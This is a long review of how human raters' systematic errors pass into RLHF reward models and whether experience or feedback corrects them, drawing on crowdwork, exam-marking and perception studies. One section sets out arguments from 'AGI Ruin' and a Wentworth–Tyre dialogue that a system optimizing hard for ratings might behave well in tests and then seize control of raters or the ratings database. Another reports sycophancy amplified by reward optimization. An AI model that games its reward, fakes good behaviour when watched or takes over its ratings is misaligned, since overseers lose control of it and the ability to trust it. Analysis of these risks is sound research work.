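# Does Experience Correct or Entrench the Systematic Errors of Human Raters?

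## Systematic errors in human feedback and why averaging does not remove them

Companies that build AI language models train them partly on the judgments of paid raters, who read a model's responses and record which ones are better. Many raters do this work for months. All of them make mistakes, and some of these mistakes are consistently biased in one direction. For example, a rater may trust confident prose more than it deserves. Practice and feedback might reduce such biases, leave them unchanged or strengthen them. Which of these happens matters for the models as well as the raters, because training teaches a model to produce whatever raters prefer.

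### From preference labels to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and training the AI system against that reward model.

In the first step a rater sees a prompt, say a question about a medicine, with two responses to it, and marks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. Developers then use a large number of labels to train the reward model, a separate model that gives any response a numerical score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

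P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. In the last step, the AI system writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the system's starting point. No rater needs to read the new responses, because the reward model's scores replace the raters' judgments. Any consistent pattern in the raters' labels, good or bad, can therefore pass through the reward model into the finished system.

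### What counts as an error

A rater's preference can be wrong in three ways. The rater may choose a response because of a false claim. The rater may depart from the guidelines, for example by picking the friendliest answer when told to pick the most accurate one. Or the rater may make a choice they would take back on reflection, for instance after noticing that the longer response only repeated itself. The first two kinds of error can be checked against the facts and the written guidelines. The third is the hardest to establish because the only standard is the rater's own considered view.

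Some of raters' consistent leanings are real preferences rather than errors. People often want the longer answer because it contains more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments with two methods of weakening the link between length and reward. Both methods lowered the reward model's overall accuracy, and the failure rate more than doubled on prompts where raters favor the longer response. A developer who treats every preference for length as an error will discard some real preferences.

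A random error is a misjudgment with no consistent direction, such as a lapse in attention or a misclick. A systematic error goes the same way each time and depends on some feature of the item or the situation. When most raters in a pool make the same systematic error, they have a shared bias. The same habit can produce random or systematic error, depending on the study's design. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), which tests AI models as judges of other models' responses, one volunteer chose "Response 1" for all 30 pairs. If the response with headings and bullet points had always come first, this would have looked like a consistent preference for formatting. The researchers had shuffled the order, so the habit could only have added random error to their result.

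### What averaging removes

Suppose that n raters score the same response, and that each score equals the true value plus a shared bias b plus individual noise with standard deviation s. If the noise is independent from one rater to the next, the average of the n scores has

mean squared error = b² + s²/n

The noise term shrinks as n grows because random errors in opposite directions cancel, but the bias term does not depend on n. With b = 0.5 and s = 1, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 1.12 for one rater, 0.59 for ten and 0.51 for a hundred, and no number of raters brings it below 0.5. Most of the reduction comes from the first ten raters, at which point bias accounts for 0.25 of the mean squared error of 0.35.

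Majority voting can make systematic errors more frequent. If each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the worse of two responses, and the raters vote independently, the majority in a group of 11 picks the worse response about 75% of the time. In a group of 101, it does so about 98% of the time. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result that people usually cite to show that larger juries are more reliable when each juror is right more often than wrong, but which also implies that adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely when each is wrong more often than right.

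Systematic errors persist even if a developer collects only one label per pair, because training the reward model pools labels across pairs. If raters choose the more flattering response 60% of the time over thousands of otherwise similar pairs, the best-fitting model scores the flattering response higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. More labels of the same kind make that estimate more precise without reducing the bias.

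Independence is itself a generous assumption. Raters who share an employer, a training session and a set of guidelines will tend to slip on the same items. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, then n raters carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten raters at ρ = 0.3 count as about 2.7, and even an unlimited number would count as only 3.3. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the formula to a workforce of 1,000 people in groups of 200. With a correlation of just 0.1 inside each group, the 1,000 count as about 48. The 0.1 is an illustration, since, as they point out, nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

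The same paper distinguishes correlation from shared bias. Correlation makes the average less precise, while a shared bias shifts it away from the true value, even if the raters' remaining errors are independent. The two effects add up. In the example above, the shared bias already sets a minimum error, and a correlation of 0.3 raises the typical error of ten raters from 0.59 to 0.79.

### How a small bias grows in training

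Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also trace a modest bias through the later steps of RLHF. They worry that stressful working conditions might shift what raters reward. This remains a hypothesis, but the arithmetic applies to a bias from any source. Suppose that a fifth of all labels come from raters who are 15 percentage points likelier than usual to choose a certain style of response. Overall preference for that style rises from 50% to 53%, and the fitted score gap is about 0.12. The last step of training multiplies the odds of the favored response by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the system near its starting point. If λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3. The formula describes an ideal end point that real training only approaches, so the true growth could be smaller or larger.

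Experiments support part of this account. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied the tendency of models to agree with a user's stated belief even when it is false. They took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. They then sampled several responses per prompt from an AI model and kept only the highest-scoring one. Larger samples produced more sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less on the majority of prompts, where it favoured correction.

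So optimization strengthens whichever tendency the reward already has, and on most of these prompts that tendency was the right one. But the experiment measured reward models, and the theorem that links them to raters assumes that the reward model fits the raters' choices well. The theorem is somewhat reassuring because it uses an average of log-odds, which gives lopsided choices heavy weight. A few pairs where nearly every rater rejects the agreeable falsehood can therefore outweigh many pairs where a slight majority accepts it.

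### Why a slightly wrong reward might be disastrous

In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In point 20, he says that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". He argues that because these errors are part of the pattern in human answers, the best predictor of those answers has to predict the errors too. Better learning therefore reproduces the errors more faithfully and gives no protection against them. Yudkowsky concludes that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximized the rewards people assign would kill those people.

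In the published dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre asks the alignment researcher John Wentworth why a reward model with a predictable bias would be catastrophic, when people would seem to lose something of value only where the model is wrong. Wentworth replies that the word "bias" is misleading because it suggests ratings that are nearly right, and small errors everywhere would do no great harm. He argues that human ratings are roughly right in many situations and wildly wrong in others, and that a system that optimizes hard for ratings will end up in situations where they are wildly wrong.

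Wentworth starts with an everyday example. Queues take up nearly all of a day at a theme park but make up perhaps a third of what people remember, so a rating given afterwards is a poor guide to how the day felt. The most extreme example is a powerful system that takes control of the raters, or of the database that stores their ratings. Tyre objects that training would punish such behaviour. Wentworth replies that a system that understood its own training well would behave well in simulated tests, because real raters judge those, but would stop behaving well once it could control the ratings.

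Tyre comes to accept the outline of the argument without being fully persuaded, and there are good reasons for reservations. Wentworth grants that point 20 describes only what follows if a system optimizes hard for ratings, and that whether training produces such a system is a separate question. A commenter on the dialogue raises a mathematical objection that selecting very hard on a flawed measure can still yield plenty of true value if the error is independent of that value and extreme errors are rare enough. Another commenter doubts that the error is independent. This doubt seems justified for human raters, since a model can deliberately cause rating errors through flattery or confident wording, and training favors outputs that fool raters.

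Tyre also asks whether the problem would disappear if the raters were omniscient, and Wentworth says that, roughly speaking, it would. Experience addresses the same gap in knowledge, but much less completely. The dialogue suggests that a small improvement in raters' average accuracy would matter little if nearly all of them were still badly wrong in the same situations.

### Which biases researchers have measured

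The best-documented systematic error involves confident wording. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave AI models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or assertively. They then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors in the responses, using Wikipedia or Google to look things up, and carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves.

| Style of response | Marked as factually wrong by crowdworkers | Marked as factually wrong by the researchers |
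|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked fewer errors in assertive responses than in cautious ones, while the researchers marked more. The crowdworkers flagged more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious responses, but only about one-eleventh as many in assertive ones. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, which helps to explain why they contained fewer errors, but not why crowdworkers marked more errors in them. The researchers concede that their own marks are not a strictly unbiased standard, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if they had made many mistakes.

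Another result from Hosking and colleagues may help explain how this happens. They sometimes paired a response with a prompt it had not been written for. Crowdworkers rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although the facts had not changed. Raters seem to form an overall impression first, which then affects their specific judgments. Ratings of overall quality also correlated with ratings of assertiveness (0.68), though this may be because good responses sound more assured.

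Newer evidence on length and flattery is more mixed. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of responses that differed, as far as possible, in only one feature, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. The majority chose the padded version in only 33.7% of pairs and the jargon-heavy version in 20.9%. Raters split about evenly on flattery. These results suggest that raters are mostly not misled by padding or jargon.

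Ordinary preference data look different. *Reward Bias Substitution* summarizes several studies in which annotators tended to choose the longer response, and reports that RLHF dramatically amplifies a slight preference for length. It also cites a finding that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which response people prefer. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. When only one of the two responses used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time; when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Reward models trained on such data scored the padded version higher in 60.1% of the matched pairs, nearly twice the rate at which humans preferred it.

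The most likely reconciliation is that in ordinary data, longer or more technical responses often have more substance too, so a preference for them is partly sound. A reward model then learns to reward the surface feature even where the substance is missing. But the conditions of the matched-pair study probably matter as well. The researchers suggest that isolating a feature makes it easier to notice. They judged vagueness themselves, but for every other feature they used online participants, who were fresh and attentive because they had to justify each choice in writing and could judge at most three pairs per study. The study does not show whether someone on their four-hundredth comparison of the week would be easier or harder to impress with length.

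The measurements from 2026 are largely inconclusive. In *Judging the Judges*, two people, one of them the study's first author, preferred the version with headings and bullet points 57% of the time (±13 points), while four of five AI judges almost always preferred it. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where members of the public compare AI models, lists length, confident tone, emojis and sycophancy as probable influences on the votes, but does not estimate how much any of them matters.

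### Missing an error or declining to flag it

A rater who fails to report mistakes may be unable to see them, or may see signs of them and hesitate to say so. Psychologists distinguish these cases by measuring sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a rater tells two kinds of item apart. The criterion is how much evidence the rater requires before giving a particular answer.

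Take two raters who each check 100 responses that contain a factual error and 100 that do not. One rater flags 80 of the faulty responses and 20 of the sound ones. The other flags 50 and 5. The second rater misses far more errors and looks much worse, but the formula

d′ = z(share of faulty responses flagged) − z(share of sound responses flagged)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, gives 1.7 for the first rater and 1.6 for the second. They tell good from bad almost equally well. The second simply wants more evidence before calling something an error.

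A rater whose criterion is too strict could catch more errors immediately by flagging more freely, but would also raise more false alarms. A rater with poor sensitivity needs knowledge, time or better tools to improve. The error rates from Hosking and colleagues do not separate correct flags from false ones, so they cannot show whether assertive wording affects raters' criterion or their sensitivity. Any claim that experience improves raters faces the same ambiguity, since experienced raters may catch more errors because their sensitivity has improved or only because they flag more freely.

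### Three meanings of experience

Different kinds of experience may have different effects on a rater's errors. A rater can judge thousands of pairs without ever learning which judgments were right, or can receive feedback after making a judgment. That feedback may be accurate, meaning that it rests on a standard independent of the raters, or it may only indicate whether other raters or staff chose the same response.

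The remaining possibility is that the pool of raters changes but no individual rater learns. Raters quit, and companies drop some of them, often for disagreeing with the rest. Imagine 100 raters, half of whom err on 10% of items and half on 30%, for an average of 20%. If 25 of the weaker raters leave, the average falls to about 17%, even though nobody has improved. If the better raters had left instead, the pool would have seemed to get worse with practice. A company that tracks only the pool's average cannot distinguish turnover from learning. To do so, it has to follow the same raters from their first week onward.

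## What repeated labeling changes when raters are not told the right answer

Raters who judge thousands of items without learning which judgments were right still get faster and settle into habits. Their attention fluctuates, and their standard for a bad response can shift. The best long-run evidence comes from people who label photographs or mark exams. These tasks have clearer right answers than comparing two AI responses, which makes errors easier to measure but limits what the results imply for preference labels.

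### Faster work at a steady level of accuracy

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analyzed about nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some workers wrote short descriptions of parts of a photograph over nine months. Others wrote questions and answers about a photograph, or checked that other people's questions and answers fitted the picture, over three months. The study focused on people who finished at least 100 tasks, which takes five to seven hours, and compared each person's accuracy at the start and end of their time on the task. The busiest 1% of description writers each worked roughly 45 eight-hour days.

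| Task | Workers with at least 100 tasks | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Verifying questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Hours of practice made workers faster but not noticeably more or less accurate. The time they took for each verification fell by about a quarter, from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4. Individual workers' accuracy changed by about three percentage points on average, with some improving and others getting worse.

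The workers' writing became a little more repetitive. The share of two-word sequences that a worker did not repeat fell from 82.4% to 78.4% in descriptions, and from 60.7% to 54.0% in questions. About 7% of description writers and 2% of question writers became much more repetitive, relying on stock sentences that suit almost any picture. Those sentences were true, so they still counted as correct. A preference rater could presumably adopt a similar shortcut, such as choosing whichever response has more headings, and an accuracy score might not reflect it.

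One explanation for such steady accuracy is that workers aim for the lowest quality that will get them paid. To test this, Hata and colleagues had 1,134 new workers verify image descriptions. Each batch of 58 included three reference items, which had established answers and served to check the rater. Some workers had to get 96% of their last 30 reference items right to have their work accepted, and others only 70%. Half of each group could see their current score.

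The stricter threshold had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. Workers averaged between 93% and 94% under the lenient threshold and about 94% to 95% under the strict one. It did affect who stayed. Of the 267 workers who faced the strict threshold and could see their score, 200 stopped working once they fell below it. That group also had the highest average accuracy (95.2%), as expected if weaker workers leave and nobody improves.

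However, the experiment mostly measured how careful workers were, because the researchers had deliberately made the reference items obvious. For one item, workers had to judge whether "a very tall sailboat" described a picture of a woman in a white dress. Almost anyone who looks will get this right, so workers had little room to improve their judgment. They could see how they were doing overall but not where they had gone wrong, so they would have had little to learn from even if the items had been hard.

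Since workers changed so little, their early work was a good guide to their later work. Among people who completed at least 200 question-writing tasks, average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy over the final tenth with an average error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points from guessing the overall average for everyone. The most accurate forecast, with an error of 1.4 points, used a worker's first 200 tasks and a curve that allowed for some early change followed by a plateau. The researchers chose that shape because many workers improved briefly over their first few tasks, with most of the learning over within an hour or so.

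These figures cover people who stayed, and only 6% of the question writers reached 100 tasks. The rest may have left because they found the work dull or were bad at it, and their accuracy might have changed differently from that of the long-term workers.

### What a majority vote cannot register

Hata and colleagues counted a description or an answer as correct if most of the other workers who checked it said so. For the verification task, accuracy meant agreement with the majority. A shared bias would therefore count as accuracy, and a bias that grew stronger in everyone could look like improvement. If two raters each independently choose the worse of two responses 60% of the time, they agree on 52% of pairs. If repetition raises their error rate to 80%, they agree on 68%. The small rise in agreement on the verification task, from 88.1% to 89.0%, could reflect slightly better judgment or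 slightly more uniform mistakes.

The researchers looked for this problem in two ways. They checked 1,000 items themselves and agreed with the majority on 98.2% of them. They also sent 15,000 items to new workers six months later, and the new majority agreed with the old one in 99.3% of cases. The second check does little to rule out a shared bias, because new workers from the same website would probably share it. The first is more convincing because, if the researchers were right, the majority was wrong about only about 2% of items, which leaves little room for a large shared error. But 2% is more than any average change in the table, so a common drift of about one point could have gone unnoticed.

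Applying the result to AI responses is a bigger difficulty. Most people are right about whether the zebras in a photograph have stripes, but raters are far worse at spotting factual errors in confident prose, as Hosking and colleagues found. If the majority answer of such raters were the standard, a rater who started to catch those errors would appear to be getting worse.

### Examiners whose marks can be checked against experts

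Exam marking provides a stronger test because testing agencies mix in answers that senior examiners have already scored. Comparing ordinary markers' scores with the senior examiners' scores will reveal a bias the markers share, unless the senior examiners have it too.

The largest of these studies, *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022), comes from the American testing company Measurement Incorporated. In it, 1,329 raters scored short written answers by school pupils on a scale from 0 to 2. Over the season, they gave 644,670 scores to answers that experts had already scored, and the raters didn't know which answers these were. Their scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.16 points on their first day, and this gap changed by less than 0.001 points per day after that. Individual raters varied a good deal from day to day, but as a group they neither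 improved nor declined, even though supervisors audited some of their scores and gave them feedback.

Raters who had worked on nine or more scoring projects were also no more accurate than those who had worked on fewer than four. This is surprising because, if the company tends to rehire its better raters, the veterans should have an advantage even if nobody learns anything on the job.

Results on the qualifying test did predict later accuracy, but only weakly. To qualify, a rater had to match the expert score on at least seven of ten answers, and had two attempts. Raters who were off by two points on any qualifying answer were later 0.02 points further from the expert scores than their peers were, a difference of about an eighth of the average gap between rater and expert scores. The link would probably look stronger among untested applicants, because the company had already turned away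 the people who failed.

Studies of essay marking in England reached similar conclusions. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) compared novices, experienced markers and team leaders scoring an English essay. The three groups were similar in overall accuracy and in how their accuracy changed over time, although individual markers fluctuated significantly. *Marker effects and examination reliability* (Baird, Hayes and colleagues, 2013) studied geography and psychology exams from 2009 to 2011 and found no evidence that markers' behavior changed during the marking period.

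There is one sign of a systematic error getting smaller. *Changes in the severity of marking*, a University of Bristol report from February 2009, analyzed quality checks on a national writing test in England. At the first check after training, new markers marked the shorter writing task 0.9 of a mark too low on average, and experienced markers 0.4 too low. By the fifth check, new markers had become more generous by half a mark and experienced markers by a quarter of a mark, which brought both closer to the expert panel. Other changes in average severity were generally not significant. The markers knew about the checks and could lose their jobs over a poor result, so they may have taken more care than usual. The agency also used the checks to remove poor markers, which may explain some of the apparent improvement.

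Raters can also become more alike without becoming more accurate. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated how severe each rater was in five successive periods of scoring an essay for a Californian exam. Over time the raters drifted towards the mean, with the harsh ones becoming milder and the mild ones harsher. If a group is on average half a mark too harsh, this convergence leaves everyone half a mark too harsh. The researchers had also hoped to learn whether feedback caused the drift, but the comparison failed, they believed, because the group leaders who relayed the feedback had influenced the raters who were supposed to go without it.

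Raters who are stable over weeks may not be stable over years. Baird and colleagues found that a marker's severity in one year moderately predicted their severity the next year in geography exams, but did not reliably predict it in psychology exams. Lamprianou, Tsagari and Kyriakou (2021), in *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination*, studied a national test of English as a foreign language from 2002 to 2014. They concluded that individual raters' severity and consistency were unstable and were difficult, though not impossible, to predict from one year to the next. This need not conflict with the forecasts from five tasks by Hata and colleagues, because their workers did one simple task for weeks or months, while the exam raters came back to new questions and new scripts after a long break. A test at the start of a project probably predicts a rater's work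 over the next few weeks better than over the following year.

A whole pool of raters can also drift over the years. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports stable scoring in mathematics but slightly increasing severity on short English answers. Essay scores became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more generous on others. The practical effect was under one point in total on scales that span 432 to 582 points. But that program used trained raters, a detailed scoring guide and hidden reference items to keep its standard steady. A preference project with looser guidelines has fewer safeguards against drift.

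### How a category widens when clear cases become rare

Crowd workers and exam markers judge a fairly constant mix of material within a season. When the mix changes, people's standards can change with it, even if they are trying to keep them fixed. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) showed this in seven experiments with Harvard students.

In the first, 21 participants saw 1,000 colored dots one at a time, each for half a second. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and participants had to say whether each one was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. One group continued with this mix. For the other group, the researchers reduced the share from the blue end in steps to 40%, 28%, 16%, and then 6% for the last 650 dots. The researchers never told participants whether their answers were right.

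The first group judged the same colors consistently throughout. The second group began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The change affected dots in the middle of the range, and participants still easily distinguished very blue dots from very purple ones. Because there is no correct answer to whether a bluish-purple dot is blue, the researchers could not calculate sensitivity or criterion in the usual way. But the pattern looks like a change in criterion, with participants coming to require less blue before calling a dot blue.

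Participants could not prevent the shift when the researchers told them about it. In the second experiment, the researchers announced at the start that blue dots would become less common, and the shift appeared anyway. In the third, they asked some participants to answer the same way if they saw a dot again, and offered another group $10 for each of the five most consistent people as well. The researchers measured the size of the shift with a coefficient from a statistical model, which has no everyday meaning but allows a comparison between groups in the same experiment:

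| Instructions, as blue dots became rare | Size of the shift relative to a group with a constant mix |
|---|---|
| No special instruction | 22.0 |
| Asked to be consistent | 27.8 |
| Asked to be consistent, with a bonus | 15.3 |

The request alone did not help, and the shift in that group was somewhat larger. The bonus reduced the shift by about 30%. So extra effort apparently helps a little, but people who are trying hard still cannot tell that their standard is moving.

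In later experiments, a sudden drop in the number of blue dots had about the same effect as a gradual one. When blue dots became more common, the category narrowed, and participants rejected dots that they had earlier called blue. The original effect also appeared in more complicated judgments. As threatening faces became rare, participants judged milder faces to be a threat. As unethical proposals became rare in a set of 240 descriptions of scientific studies, participants acting as an ethics committee rejected ambiguous proposals that they would have approved at the start.

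Whether such a shift is an error depends on the purpose of the category. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper's idea of a ripe banana should depend on which bananas are in the shop, but a radiologist's idea of a tumor should not depend on how many tumors have turned up that morning. Similarly, a rater flagging responses that break a written rule should not let the number of recent violations change what counts as one.

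A rater might check 1,000 responses a week for factual errors, 500 of which contain a clear error. A better model then reduces that number to 60. If the rater now also flags 10% of the other 940 responses, perhaps for claims that are only loosely worded, the weekly total is 154, and more than half of the flagged responses would have passed before. The developer would underestimate how much the model had improved. If all the raters work through the same stream of responses, they will tend to shift in the same direction and develop a shared bias.

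A preference label may be less exposed to this effect, because the rater compares two responses instead of judging each against a remembered standard. But the rater's reasons, such as "this one contains an error", can still shift if the rater starts to count smaller faults as errors. The experiments lasted only one session, so they don't show whether a standard keeps moving over months or returns to its starting point overnight. They also all withheld feedback, and accurate feedback can reverse the direction of the effect.

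### Lapses of attention within a session

A few people's accuracy drops sharply over a single session. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) designed a system that decides when to pass a question to a human and is meant to detect when that person's performance is declining. They looked for real examples of such decline in CIFAR-10H, a dataset for which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. Average accuracy was 94.9%.

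The researchers compared each worker's first 100 answers with the second 100. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for 18 workers (0.7%). If everyone had average accuracy, chance alone would produce only one or two such drops. Other workers labeled the same photographs accurately, so harder photographs were not the cause. Half of the 18 passed the dataset's attention checks, so such simple checks miss some serious lapses.

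Mou and colleagues then selected three workers for their simulations. One was almost perfect for 120 photographs and then deteriorated abruptly. Another briefly fell to about 15% accuracy and recovered fully. The third improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers chose these workers because they drifted in clear and varied ways, so their curves show how a rater's accuracy can change but not how often such changes occur.

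Lapses like these probably harm a dataset less than a steady bias would. With ten categories, 15% accuracy is close to guessing, and guesses are spread across many labels. CIFAR-10H has about 51 labels per image, so a few inattentive workers barely affect the majority label. They would do more harm in preference data with only one label per pair, but even there random choices mainly weaken the signal, unless a tired rater develops a habit such as choosing the longer response.

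Fatigue can also push errors in one direction. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading breast X-rays, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The extra false alarms could reflect a weaker ability to tell healthy cases from diseased ones or a greater readiness to call a case abnormal, and specificity alone cannot distinguish the two.

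### Whether distressing work changes what raters reward

None of these studies could have detected the slower kind of change that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe. They suggest that months of stressful work may alter a rater's mood, attention and emotional self-control, which they call a rater state shift, and they worry that this might change what raters reward. The shift becomes a problem for training only if it affects which response the rater chooses.

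They expect raters under strain to favor responses that immediately acknowledge emotion, offer unconditional validation, mirror the user's feelings and postpone advice. Raters might carry this strain over from labeling violent or abusive content for the same contractor, or it might come from conversations in the preference task that concern abuse, self-harm or grief.

The paper makes five predictions, and only the first is directly about raters. Their preference for unconditional validation should rise steadily as they see more distressing content. The other four predictions are about the finished AI models. The validating style should be strongest in answers to people in distress and weakest in answers to neutral questions. Models trained by different groups of raters should differ most on emotional topics. Affected models should offer much more validation than advice or referral. They should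 also be more likely to engage than to refuse when a message falls between a plea for support and a safety risk.

No rater data exist yet to test any of this. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label unsafe material, and little of it concerns preference raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study with 200 prompts and three training stages of an open model, Tulu 3, to test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable, but the study cannot trace that style to any rater's condition. A company might also have made its model warm on purpose, which would produce some of the same patterns.

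Testing the first prediction requires records of individual raters over time, which AI companies and their contractors hold. Even a clear upward trend would be hard to interpret, because the mix of conversations might have changed over the same months, or the raters who disliked effusive responses might have left sooner. Hata and colleagues followed workers whose accuracy stayed stable, but those workers were describing ordinary photographs. A person's taste in emotional tone could change without affecting that work, so the result does not count against the hypothesis. The hypothesis would be weakened if a group of raters' preferences on distressing conversations stayed level for months, after allowing for changes in topic, guidelines and the model that wrote the responses.

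## What accurate feedback corrects and what it leaves alone

Raters who are told after each item whether they judged it correctly can learn which kind of mistake they make most often. In many experiments, this feedback reduces a general bias towards one answer. It less reliably improves raters' ability to tell good items from bad ones, and they can learn a standard from it that fits the practice items but not later work.

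### How "right" and "wrong" move a rater's criterion

Suppose a rater checks responses for factual errors. Each response gives the rater some impression that it contains an error, and the rater flags it if the impression is strong enough. Faulty responses give stronger impressions on average, but some sound responses look suspicious and some faulty ones look fine. The gap between the two averages corresponds to d′, and the point at which the rater starts to flag is the criterion, which psychologists calculate as

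c = −½ × [z(share of faulty responses flagged) + z(share of sound responses flagged)]

Zero means the rater leans neither way. A positive value means the rater is conservative (slow to flag), and a negative value means liberal (quick to flag).

Suppose a conservative rater flags 50% of faulty responses and 7% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.7. In a batch with 100 of each, this rater misses 50 errors and raises 7 false alarms. Most "wrong" feedback therefore follows responses the rater let through, and the obvious remedy is to flag more. Once the rater flags 77% of faulty responses and 23% of sound ones, there are 23 mistakes of each kind, so the feedback no longer favors flagging more or less. Total mistakes have fallen from 57 to 46, but d′ is still about 1.5.

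The rater has not had to learn anything about factual errors. A rater who is told "wrong" learns that the verdict was mistaken, but not which sentence was false or which warning sign they overlooked. To raise d′, they would have to look at different things or weigh them differently. They might work out how by comparing many corrected cases, but flagging more often is much easier and helps immediately.

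*The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* shows how readily people make this adjustment. The researchers falsely told some of their 622 participants that they tended to remember things that had not appeared, and others that they tended to forget things that had. On the next memory test, each group guarded against the error it had been told about. The average criterion was 0.40 in the first group, −0.15 in the second and 0.16 among people who received no feedback.

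Truthful feedback does not always have this effect. *Striatal prediction errors support dynamic control of declarative memory decisions* notes that it typically leaves the criterion unchanged in tests of recognition memory. The researchers moved the criterion with false feedback, telling participants "Correct!" after about 70% of their false alarms. Truthful feedback may have little effect because people in an ordinary memory test already make misses and false alarms at similar rates, so they have little reason to change.

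### Less bias but the same sensitivity

Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, tested whether feedback does more than move the criterion. In two experiments, a total of 518 adults did a perceptual task, about half with feedback after every trial and the rest with none. Feedback reduced response bias, the tendency to favor one answer whatever the evidence, but did not affect sensitivity, even after seven days of training.

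Feedback had a similarly mixed effect on confidence. It improved calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right, but it did not make them better at telling which of their own answers were wrong. A rater who feels 90% sure of every label but is right 70% of the time can become well calibrated by feeling 70% sure of every label. That confidence is more accurate overall, but it doesn't help a developer find the 30% of labels that are wrong.

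Haddara and Rahnev conclude that, at least in perception, feedback helps because people use it to adjust their strategy, not because it automatically reinforces successful responses. If so, feedback should work best on errors that a simple change of strategy can fix.

Feedback can correct errors outside perception, such as people's tendency to forecast higher inflation than occurs. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, found that telling people the true figure after each forecast reduced this error and their overconfidence. The improvement lasted after the feedback stopped, so people had learned something rather than just tried harder while being checked. But this error is easy to correct, because someone whose forecasts are usually too high can lower them all.

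Feedback does less to correct other biases. *Soccer Offside Judgments in Laypersons with Different Types of Static Displays* found that people without feedback leaned towards judging a player not offside, with a criterion of 0.25. The criterion was 0.19 among 28 people who received simple feedback, and the difference was not statistically significant. Their sensitivity (d′) was lower, at 1.93 compared with 2.25. The two groups took part in separate experiments, so feedback may not have caused the lower sensitivity, but there is little sign that it corrected the bias.

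People also tend to give extra weight to evidence that supports a choice they have already made. *Feedback reduces but does not eliminate confirmation bias* (Maechler, Donner and Stocker, 2024) reports that feedback weakened this tendency in a small perceptual experiment but did not remove it. A preference rater who favors one response after its first paragraph may have a similar problem, and feedback on the final choice would not show where the judgment went wrong.

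### When feedback teaches people what to look for

The experiment most similar to preference labeling had a more encouraging result. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 native Czech speakers read pairs of texts, one written by a person and one by an AI, and judged which was which. Participants who received feedback after each pair became significantly more accurate and better calibrated. Many had started with false ideas about AI writing, such as how rigid its style would be, and the feedback helped correct them.

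The corrected misconceptions suggest that participants improved by using better clues. They could also have improved by giving up a habit of favoring the first or second text. A general change in criterion cannot easily explain the improvement, because every pair contained one text of each kind and nobody could do better by answering "AI" more often.

This need not contradict Haddara and Rahnev. People who judge simple images may already be close to the limits of their eyesight, whereas the Czech readers held mistaken beliefs that they could unlearn. A rater who takes confident wording as a sign of accuracy is probably more like the Czech readers.

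Sensitivity sometimes improves with feedback, even in perception. *Spatial Frequency Tuning and Transfer of Perceptual Learning for Motion Coherence* reports robust learning in a motion task only when participants received feedback after each trial, although other studies have found learning without it. In *Different types of feedback change decision criterion and sensitivity differently*, feedback given once per block of trials affected sensitivity but not the decision criterion. The criterion may have stayed the same because block feedback does not draw attention to each mistake.

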